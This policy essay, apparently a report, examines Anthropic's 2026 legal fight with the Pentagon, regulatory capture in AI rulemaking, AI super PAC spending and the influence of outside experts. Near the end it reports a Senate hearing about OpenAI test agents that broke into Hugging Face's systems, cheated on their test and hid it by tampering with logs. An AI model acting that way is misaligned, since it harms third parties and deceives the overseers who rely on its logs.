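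The military operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January made things worse. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the capture. Michael later wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions about a sensitive operation had made him doubt whether the company would keep its software running. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

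Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to Lin's order, but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from government work. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential and use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing critical supplies, to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

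Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

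### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review a designation under the newer one. Both laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier that poses a risk to its systems, but they define the risk differently.

| | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
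|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the US military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures for the time being | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2–1 |
| Why the government acted, in the court's view | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

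The March injunction left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers (Lin, 2026). When the appeals court refused to pause the other designation, its judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference with military AI during a war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Under the two rulings, Anthropic could keep its contracts with civilian agencies but couldn't sign new defence contracts, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*.

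In August, Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

The Pentagon did not change course. Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported on 3 September that the administration did not fully agree about the company. But Michael had a legal basis for his statement, because Lin's judgment did not cover the designation under the 2018 law.

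The appeals court upheld that designation three weeks later. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law applies to anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. He accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble. Anthropic could not alter the models already installed, but this didn't help its case, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and the Pentagon will keep needing new versions.

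Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should mean deliberate subversion and deceit, and that Congress had not meant the law to cover a supplier that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. She has a point, since every developer shapes its models through training, so Katsas's reasoning could apply to any of them.

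The case drew unusually broad support for Anthropic. The docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists one outside brief for the government and fifteen for the company, filed in late April by groups that included former military leaders, Catholic theologians, civil liberties organisations and employees of OpenAI and Google. After Anthropic lost, 17 former officials from both political parties warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026).

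Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November, and the designation remains in force while it considers the request.

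### What OpenAI agreed to

Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but said it had kept three limits: no use for mass surveillance of Americans, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions about people, such as social credit scores.

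As safeguards, OpenAI also said it would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety software and keep employees with security clearances involved. After a public backlash, Altman admitted the company had rushed the announcement, and within days the two sides added clearer wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans.

OpenAI published only excerpts of the contract at the time, and they leave room for doubt. The weapons clause applied where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI replied that the contract held the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when it was signed. In a memo to Anthropic's staff that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge because Anthropic competes with OpenAI.

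Anthropic's written limits were stricter, since they applied even to legal uses, but the company had no way to detect a breach. If OpenAI does run its own safety software in the cloud, it may be able to notice some misuse and refuse to take part. That would make its weaker wording easier to enforce. It would also mean that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic partly because it feared the company might interfere with a model, then signed with OpenAI, which claimed more power to do so. This makes the official explanation for the blacklisting harder to believe.

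Anthropic may have improved OpenAI's terms. On 24 February, Hegseth said that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Three days later, OpenAI claimed to have secured protections on both surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI's employees and customers were also pressing it, but Anthropic's public refusal, which lost it the contract, had made those two issues hard for any developer to ignore. This is probably the best evidence that Anthropic had influence in the dispute.

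### The government still wanted Mythos

On 7 April, Anthropic announced a programme to use Claude Mythos Preview to defend computer systems. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies. Ten days later, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on the model, and both sides spoke well of the meeting. Lin cites news reports from around then that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies that wanted Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying it.

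The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so if the reports are right, one part of the department was installing Anthropic's most powerful model while others were removing its older ones. In May, the government's lawyer told the appeals court that the main problem was trust, while officials were working out how to adopt Mythos.

### Did the influence end when Anthropic used it?

A critic of the seat-at-the-table argument can say that Anthropic had a voice only while it agreed with its customer. The Pentagon tolerated the company's two limits until it wanted them removed, then replaced it with another supplier. The Pentagon's standard contract language now allows any lawful use, which is the opposite of what Anthropic asked for. Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that by September Michael was also dismissing a widely shared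 warning about AI from one of the company's researchers. Anthropic's cleared staff and years of good service had not made him more willing to listen.

A defender can argue that Mythos is why Anthropic's chief executive was in talks with the White House within two months of such a public fight. A company without a frontier model would have had nothing the government wanted. Anthropic's models were good enough that officials worked around their own ban to use them.

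Mythos kept Anthropic's access to officials open, but nothing public shows that those talks gave the company any say over surveillance, autonomous weapons, or any other rule on military AI. The renewed contact also did not stop the Commerce Department from forcing two newer Anthropic models offline in June. Counting the Mythos meetings as a success for the seat-at-the-table argument would require identifying a policy they changed.

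The courts' disagreement about motive also matters here. If Lin is right, the government punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and a supplier that wants to keep its contracts has to stay quiet. That is a serious problem for a company that hopes to warn the world about dangerous AI. If Katsas is right, a supplier can say what it likes but can't refuse a term that the Pentagon considers essential. (The atomic scientists also found after 1945 that access was easy to lose.)

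Michael's email of 4 March suggests that quiet bargaining might have achieved more. Lin thought the evidence plausibly showed that the government would have made a deal after publicly punishing the company. The contract draft attached to the email could show which limits the Pentagon was ready to accept. If it contained real restrictions on surveillance or weapons, Anthropic had more bargaining power than the blacklisting suggests.

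### Who depended on whom

The Pentagon could not drop Claude immediately. Trump gave it six months, and the military was fighting a war for part of that time. But by 10 September it had moved 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to Constantin. The next day, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials expected to move the rest within weeks. Any leverage Anthropic had from being hard to replace therefore lasted about seven months. The Pentagon had made the switch easier in 2025 by signing with four developers instead of one.

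The contract mattered little to Anthropic. It was worth at most $100 million a year on average, and investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, as Axios reported. The government's measures threatened its other business. More than 100 corporate customers, many of them frightened, contacted Anthropic about the measures. The company estimated that under the full measures it would lose half to all of its defence-related revenue, and that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by several billion dollars. One partner switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration that was unrelated to defence.

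A developer that supplies the military to influence it also gives the military a way to influence the developer. That pressure can threaten far more than the contract's value, because many private companies also work for the government and would rather stay out of a dispute between it and the developer. Anthropic was able to refuse because it had a strong product and plenty of other customers. A smaller supplier with the same principles might have given in, which is a reasonable argument for having a careful company at the frontier.

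### What a contract can do that a law can't

Under an "all lawful uses" term, the law is the only limit on what the military can do with a model. A contract can instead forbid specific legal uses, and can do so years before legislators address them. It can also set limits for a single model. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was largely specific to Claude, which he argued was not yet reliable enough. A developer can loosen such a limit when it releases a better model, without waiting the years a legislature might take to amend a statute.

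Contracts can also cover uses that legislators have chosen not to regulate. Constantin notes that the EU's AI Act excludes defence entirely, so it places no restrictions on a European army that buys an AI model, but the supplier could still ask for restrictions in the contract.

But a contract binds only the parties that sign it, so the Pentagon could avoid Anthropic's limits by buying from someone else. A law could bind every agency, whichever supplier it used. It could also give people under surveillance a right to sue, which they don't have under the contract. Courts and congressional committees could check whether the military was obeying the law, whereas Anthropic had no way to check whether the military was keeping to the contract.

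*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for a think tank close to the administration, argues that the military faces too much uncertainty if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses. This is a fair objection even for someone who dislikes mass surveillance, because voters did not choose Anthropic to set military policy, and the next company to refuse a lawful order might have worse reasons. But the objection does not justify the blacklisting, since the Pentagon could have bought from another company.

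A federal law would answer Thayer's objection and protect Americans from surveillance whichever model the military used. Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework while it was fighting the Pentagon in court, and the four risks the framework covers do not include mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which both backed Anthropic in court, have no military contracts to lose and could ask Congress for such a law.

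## Whether the rules serve the companies that helped write them

A developer can influence a rule without making the public safer. Critics often accuse AI companies of regulatory capture, but some mean that the companies want strict rules and others mean that they want weak ones.

### Stigler and his critics

The modern theory comes from the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argued that regulation is usually acquired by the industry it governs and is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Stigler thought established companies would rather have a rule that kept out new rivals than a cash subsidy, because new rivals would soon claim a share of the cash. The US aviation regulator, for example, had not allowed any new major airlines since it was created in 1938.

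Stigler also studied the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were looser in states with good roads, many farm trucks, and railways that mostly carried freight too far for trucks to compete. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and could take business from the trains.

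Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". Its theory is also too broad. ProMarket (2021) noted on the article's fiftieth anniversary that industries oppose new rules so often that they can't have wanted all of them.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think people diagnose capture far too easily. They give the example of Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who wrote to a railway president in 1892 advising him not to fight the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected its supervision to satisfy the public while remaining "almost entirely nominal". Writers have since quoted the letter as evidence that the railways controlled the commission, but it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome predicted.

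The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes a two-part definition of capture. Regulation must repeatedly favour the industry over the public, and the industry must have brought this about by its own "intent and action". By this definition, a bad law that legislators wrote without the industry's help is not capture, and neither is a good law that a company lobbied for.

People disagree about what the public interest is, so Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that the purpose written into a statute can stand in for it. That works for an agency enforcing an existing law, but it is less useful for AI, where companies are still lobbying over what the statutes should say.

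### Why AI is vulnerable

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three conditions that make regulatory capture more likely: fast innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few hands. AI has all three. Officials who know they lack expertise ask for it, and the people who have it mostly work for the companies. By the time an agency has learned enough to check what it was told, the technology has changed. Secrecy makes this worse, because outsiders can't correct claims about a model they haven't seen.

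Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, thinks safety rules in particular have enormous potential for capture. Most people support them, which makes them good cover for a company that wants to use the law to enrich itself. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a similar point with the story of bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted the same ban because it brought them customers. In this comparison, AI safety advocates are the Baptists, and a company like Anthropic could be both a Baptist and a bootlegger.

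Groups other than AI companies might also capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to doctors, lawyers, banks, schools and media companies, who could lose business to AI and might want a regulator to hold it back.

None of this shows regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss compare such evidence to a murder case in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son. The police should talk to the son, but a jury shouldn't convict him because of the argument alone.

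### What policy experts said in 2024

The most detailed study of how AI companies influence American policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The researchers held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, think tank staff, and a few experts from Britain and the EU. They were shown a list of ways companies might influence policy, asked to add to it, and then asked which mattered most for AI.

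| Channel | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer officials towards certain problems and solutions | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby through meetings, dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund research or supply the computing power it needs | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts about their models, or release only the flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for engineers and famous executives | 7 |
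| Media capture | Pay for sponsored articles and co-host media events | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |

The numbers show which channels experts noticed, which may differ from the ones that changed policy. The list could also have suggested some of their answers. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models, so the companies' views are missing.

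Several interviewees counted voluntary safety policies as agenda-setting. The researchers give Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an example and add that such agenda-setting isn't always harmful. The former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may do this because it wants the law to require what it already does, so that it pays nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up. That fits SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed partly because it would formalise existing practice. The law may still be good for safety if the practice is good and the competitors were careless.

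Another interviewee thought the biggest channel of influence was the appearance of industry consensus, because governments often defer to it. If so, one frontier developer can make a real difference by publicly disagreeing with the rest. This is the study's best support for the seat-at-the-table argument. Anthropic's opposition to the ten-year ban on state AI laws, which most of its rivals wanted, fits this account.

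Most of the interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. Their main fear was that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors. One of them said the idea of regulatory barriers didn't apply to "billion-dollar training runs". A company with the money for such a run can also afford a compliance department.

### Strict rules and the Sacks accusation

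The best-known accusation against Anthropic is that it wants strict rules to shut out smaller rivals. In October 2025, its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", as 404 Media reported. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

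Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei published a long rebuttal, saying that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that SB 53 spared smaller companies. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, called Anthropic "one of the good guys", though Fortune (2025) noted that his firm had invested in it. Sacks is also a venture capitalist, so he too had an interest in how the law treats startups.

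Sacks was wrong about who caused the state laws. Advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and the California Senate had passed it unanimously before Anthropic endorsed it. (If he had been right, the case for a seat at the table would be much stronger. Anthropic's supporters and its angriest critics both have reasons to exaggerate its influence.)

He was mostly wrong about startups as well. A startup that builds an app on someone else's model has no duties under SB 53, and a small frontier developer is exempt from the heavier ones. In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic also asked for less detailed testing rules and a cost threshold that would exempt small companies that adapt existing models, which a company trying to keep out small rivals would not have done.

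There is also little reason to think the fear is invented. Amodei co-wrote a paper on the risk of AI accidents in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. He could still be mistaken about the danger, and Anthropic could profit from his belief even if it is sincere.

### What size thresholds do

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after he vetoed SB 1047, defines a threshold as a simple rule that compares a quantity, such as computing power, with a set value. Companies above the value get more scrutiny. Such thresholds are common. American employment law, for example, exempts some businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from keeping certain records.

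Revenue thresholds matter because much of the cost of compliance is fixed, as *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) explains. Suppose a law costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. SB 53's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue therefore removes the worst of the burden on small companies, but leaves some of the burden on a medium-sized developer trying to catch up with Anthropic or OpenAI.

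A rule that exempts small firms may still serve the large ones that helped write it. Stigler found that political decisions routinely favour small companies, because they have more political strength than their size suggests. When the US government limited oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest ones 3.8%. A large company may accept an exemption simply because it removes small firms' reason to oppose the bill.

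Exemptions can also reduce safety. A well-funded laboratory with no products could train a very dangerous model and still avoid SB 53's heavier duties because it has no revenue. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework would close that gap by also covering developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. On this small point, Anthropic's interest coincides with safety, since such a laboratory would be a competitor.

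### Weak rules that spare the leaders

More of the evidence fits the opposite accusation, that companies weaken the rules that bind them. In a chapter of the book they edited, Moss and Carpenter call this "corrosive capture" and write that it is probably now much more common than attempts to expand regulation. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* reports, for example, that Google and Microsoft urged the EU to regulate the companies that use general-purpose models instead of the ones that build them.

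In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) counted 249 instances of 27 capture mechanisms in 100 news articles. Companies and officials most often justified them by arguing for fewer rules, saying that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, or that the national interest requires restraint in regulating. The count does not measure how much capture there is, as the researchers acknowledge, and it depends on which disputes journalists chose to cover.

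*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that safety work itself holds off regulation. Companies say that their tests for dangerous abilities are rigorous enough to support voluntary safety frameworks, but also that the science of testing is too young for detailed laws. Governments and universities then help to improve the tests, which makes the voluntary frameworks look more respectable and a law seem less urgent. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land to deprive a larger fire of fuel.

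One of their examples is Anthropic's response to SB 1047, in which the company called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". They also worry about outside evaluators who depend on the companies, and compare these evaluators to the credit rating agencies that took money from the banks whose bonds they rated. They are careful not to claim that the tests are useless or that the companies are insincere.

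Events since then have partly supported Yew and Judge. Voluntary frameworks did not prevent laws in California and New York, but those laws let each company decide what to promise, which is close to the outcome they feared. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped saying it was too early and asked for mandatory evaluation and a federal power to block releases. A company that only wanted delay would not have done that. But the draft bill it was showing to Congress that autumn let evaluators certify themselves, the same arrangement that failed with the rating agencies.

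### Liability in Illinois

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI went beyond asking for light rules and supported Illinois's SB 3444. The bill would shield frontier developers from liability for catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill.

The important gap in this bill is its treatment of negligence. Most companies have to pay when their carelessness hurts people, but under it a careless frontier developer that had published its reports would not, and the victims would bear the cost. A cap on damages or compulsory insurance would address the concern that unlimited liability would keep useful models off the market, without excusing carelessness.

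Anthropic deserves credit for opposing the shield, which would have protected it too. Its opposition was also consistent with its earlier plan for SB 1047, which relied on liability to deter developers from writing poor safety protocols. Because the two companies disagreed, "what AI companies want" is too vague a standard for judging regulatory capture.

### The letter on open-weight models

In July 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia led a letter on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

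Safety could explain Anthropic's refusal to sign, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, and users can train away its safeguards. But Anthropic also sells access to closed models and loses customers when a free alternative is good enough. Huang has the opposite interest, because Nvidia sells chips to people who run downloaded models. Anthropic lost some goodwill but no money by declining to sign, so the refusal is weak evidence of its motives. Better evidence would be whether it supports restrictions only on dangerous open-weight models or also on ones that merely compete with Claude.

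### Election spending

Only four of the interviews in early 2024 singled out donations. By 2026, AI money was a major part of the midterm elections. Most of it went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, the largest network, opposes state AI laws and wants a single, light federal standard. Birhane and colleagues name the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among its founders. The network said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main opponent, Public First, supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's political arm in February 2026.

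Sledge (2026) tracked the spending for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises the results. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) on one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores. Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, lost in June. Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog group claims that this broke disclosure rules.

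If the examples in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) are typical, few of the advertisements tried to persuade anyone about AI policy. One praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", and another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Such spending is meant to win the gratitude of those who get elected and to frighten others. A state legislator who watched what happened to Bores might well hesitate to sponsor an AI bill.

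The AI super PACs' plan seems to have worked badly in November. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans they supported lost. Public First called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but Democrats did well nationally, so many of those candidates might have lost anyway. By late October, the super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races.

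Anthropic's donation complicates the seat-at-the-table argument because a rich philanthropist could have given the same $20 million without building a model, though Anthropic has the money because it builds them. The gift also makes it harder to separate the company from its outside allies. Brad Carson, who attacked the preemption clause in the June draft of the federal bill, helps to run Public First. He deserves the same scrutiny as an academic with industry funding. The money doesn't seem to have bought his agreement, since he kept opposing preemption while Anthropic was circulating a draft that included it.

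### Four tests

Four questions help determine whether a rule protects the public or a company: who pays for it, who is exempt, who judges compliance, and whether the company that supports it bears more of the cost than its rivals do.

The last test is the hardest to pass and the most informative. If a company fails it, an official can learn very little from the company's support about whether the rule is good. Failing is no evidence of bad faith, since a company may be right to support a rule that suits it.

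| Law or draft | Who pays | Who is exempt | Who judges compliance | Does it cost its backer more than rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign | Models below the AI Act's risk threshold | The developer first, then the AI Office | Anthropic: only compared with companies that didn't sign |
| SB 1047, final text | Developers, for audits and fines | Most models that cost under $100 million to train | Auditors whom the developer hires, and the courts | Anthropic: no clear difference |
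| SB 53 | Developers, for reports and small fines | Smaller developers, from the heavier duties | The attorney general, against promises the developer wrote | Anthropic: no, it already did most of this |
| RAISE Act, final text | As in SB 53, with higher fines for repeat violations | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, plus a state office that can add rules | Anthropic: no |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Developers, who hire their own evaluators | Developers, from state safety laws | Self-certified evaluators, then a federal court | Anthropic: no |
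| SB 3444 | Victims of careless developers | Frontier developers that publish reports, from much of their liability | The courts, but only for intent or recklessness | OpenAI: no, it would save money |
| Chip bills, December 2026 | Nvidia and other suppliers | Buyers in the United States | The Commerce Department, with some oversight by Congress | Anthropic: no, its Chinese rivals would lose most |

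Most of the exemptions look reasonable, apart from those in SB 3444 and Anthropic's draft bill. The column on who judges compliance is more worrying. In every row except the chip bills, the developer writes at least part of the standard it has to meet, chooses who checks it, or both.

No company in the table backed a rule that clearly cost it more than it cost its main rivals. Anthropic has accepted such costs elsewhere, when it stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies and refused the Pentagon's terms, but those were decisions about its own business.

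The waiting period that Amodei proposed in November 2026 could be the first exception, depending on how Congress wrote it. If every developer had to wait before using a new model for AI research, the company with the best model would give up the most, and that may well be Anthropic. A limit on how fast anyone's models could improve would instead favor the leading company, because its competitors would have no way to catch up.

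## What experts without a frontier model achieved

Since 2023, outside experts have drafted one major AI rule and supplied much of the content of another, so rule makers do not listen only to frontier developers. But these experts also failed to get some of what they wanted most, and several of their successes depended on a company giving them access.

These experts have standing for different reasons. Academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell owe theirs to research they did long before Anthropic existed. Former lab staff such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI, can also describe what they saw inside the companies. Evaluators such as METR know about unreleased models because developers give them access. Public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute have government backing, but they too mostly test models by agreement with the companies.

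### Two statements in one spring

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on technological risks, published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The institute also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk. No lab paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk launched his own frontier developer, xAI, the same year.

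In April, a dozen members of the European Parliament, several of them negotiating the AI Act, responded to the letter. They called parts of it alarmist but agreed with its core message, promised rules for very powerful AI in the Act, and asked for an international summit. The final Act does put duties on such models. But ChatGPT had been out for almost five months by then, and European lawmakers were already debating general-purpose AI, so the letter probably sped up rules that were coming anyway.

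The Center for AI Safety organised the statement on extinction risk that scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed in May. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual speech to the European Parliament that September.

Many of the same scientists signed both texts, but only the May statement had the leading developers' support, and governments received it much more warmly. This is some evidence for the weak version of the seat-at-the-table argument, but not strong evidence, because the statement contained no specific request and politicians could agree with it without committing to anything. Altman and Hassabis would also presumably have signed it without Amodei.

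The idea of slowing down reached Congress more than three years later, in the SAFE AI Act, after Amodei and OpenAI had both come round to some version of it. Developers' support may have helped get the proposal into a bill when professors' support had not. But in the meantime AI agents had broken into another company's computers, and models had become far more capable than GPT-4. Those developments might have been enough to produce the bill, whoever was asking for it.

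### Experts who wrote the text

The EU's Code of Practice contradicts the strong version of the argument, that rule makers listen only to developers. Independent experts chaired all of its working groups, including Bengio, who chaired the one on how developers should reduce severe risks. Developers had better access than most participants, since the Commission gave them separate workshops with the chairs, but they still had to persuade people who didn't work for them.

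California is a better case for measuring influence, because the dates are public. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three experts to lead a study: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Early in 2025, Senator Wiener's new bill, SB 53, mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. The Senate voted unanimously for this narrower bill in May. On 17 June, the experts recommended that developers disclose more about safety and that the state collect reports of serious incidents. On 9 July, Wiener added both to the bill and credited the experts.

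This is about as strong as evidence of influence gets, because the recommendation was in writing, the text changed within weeks in a way that altered what companies had to do, and the bill's author said why. The experts also gave Newsom political cover, much as a friendly company might have done. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, so nobody could easily dismiss the study as the work of alarmists, though she also runs an AI start-up and so had commercial interests. The experts got less of what they wanted on verification. They had recommended outside assessment of companies' safety claims, but legislators removed the bill's independent audits that September.

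The *International AI Safety Report* has had less visible effects. The governments at Bletchley Park commissioned it, and Bengio leads about a hundred experts who review what scientists know about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Its terms bar it from recommending policies. The California experts drew on it, which gave it one route into law, but it did not set the agenda even at the summits it was written for. The first edition appeared twelve days before the Paris summit, where leaders talked mostly about investment.

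The UN General Assembly then created its own scientific panel in August 2025 and approved the panel's 40 members the following February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel can summarise evidence but can't prescribe policy. It was not purely the work of outsiders either, since a UN advisory body co-chaired by a senior Google executive had proposed it in 2024. It is too early to credit the panel with changing any rule.

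### Former insiders and campaigners

Kokotajlo's first success was against his old employer, OpenAI. When he left in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement that would have stopped him from criticising the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would not enforce them. No law changed, but it became easier for other former staff to speak to legislators.

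In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published "AI 2027", a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and humans may lose control. Vice President JD Vance said in an interview that May that he had read it. Asked whether the United States might pause if things went badly, he worried that China would not. The administration went on pressing for faster AI development, and there is no sign that the scenario changed a decision.

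All five witnesses at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 were outside experts. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that the hearing was about an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The witnesses were Kokotajlo, METR's president Chris Painter, Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluator Apollo Research, a law professor and an industrial security executive. Altman had declined an invitation, according to the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley.

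Painter told the senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. Roughly 1,200 had joined a shared message board, and about 700 had taken part in the break-in. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and had spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. "These are our warning shots," Hobbhahn said. Outside evaluators explained the event without OpenAI present, although Leicht had thought frontier developers would be among the very few able to recognise and explain such an event.

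The hearing also showed the limits of what experts can achieve by explaining. Two senators, a Democrat and a Republican, worried that slowing down would help China. Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause, but Congress had passed no such law by December. The day before the hearing, six companies had signed the White House Accord with the president, an agreement that didn't require the outside experts' signatures.

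In Britain, ControlAI, a small campaign group with no AI model of its own, approached lawmakers one at a time. By its own count, it has briefed more than 150 of them, and 112 have backed its campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI. Lawmakers get nothing from the group in return for their support. However, Britain still has no law imposing such rules, and Burnham's government has put an international agreement first.

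ControlAI may have influenced what Parliament now asks about. In September 2026, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) listed possible questions for the companies, including whether the law should require safety testing before release. That is close to what the campaign wants. But the summer's incidents could explain the question just as well, and nobody has published evidence that would distinguish between the two explanations.

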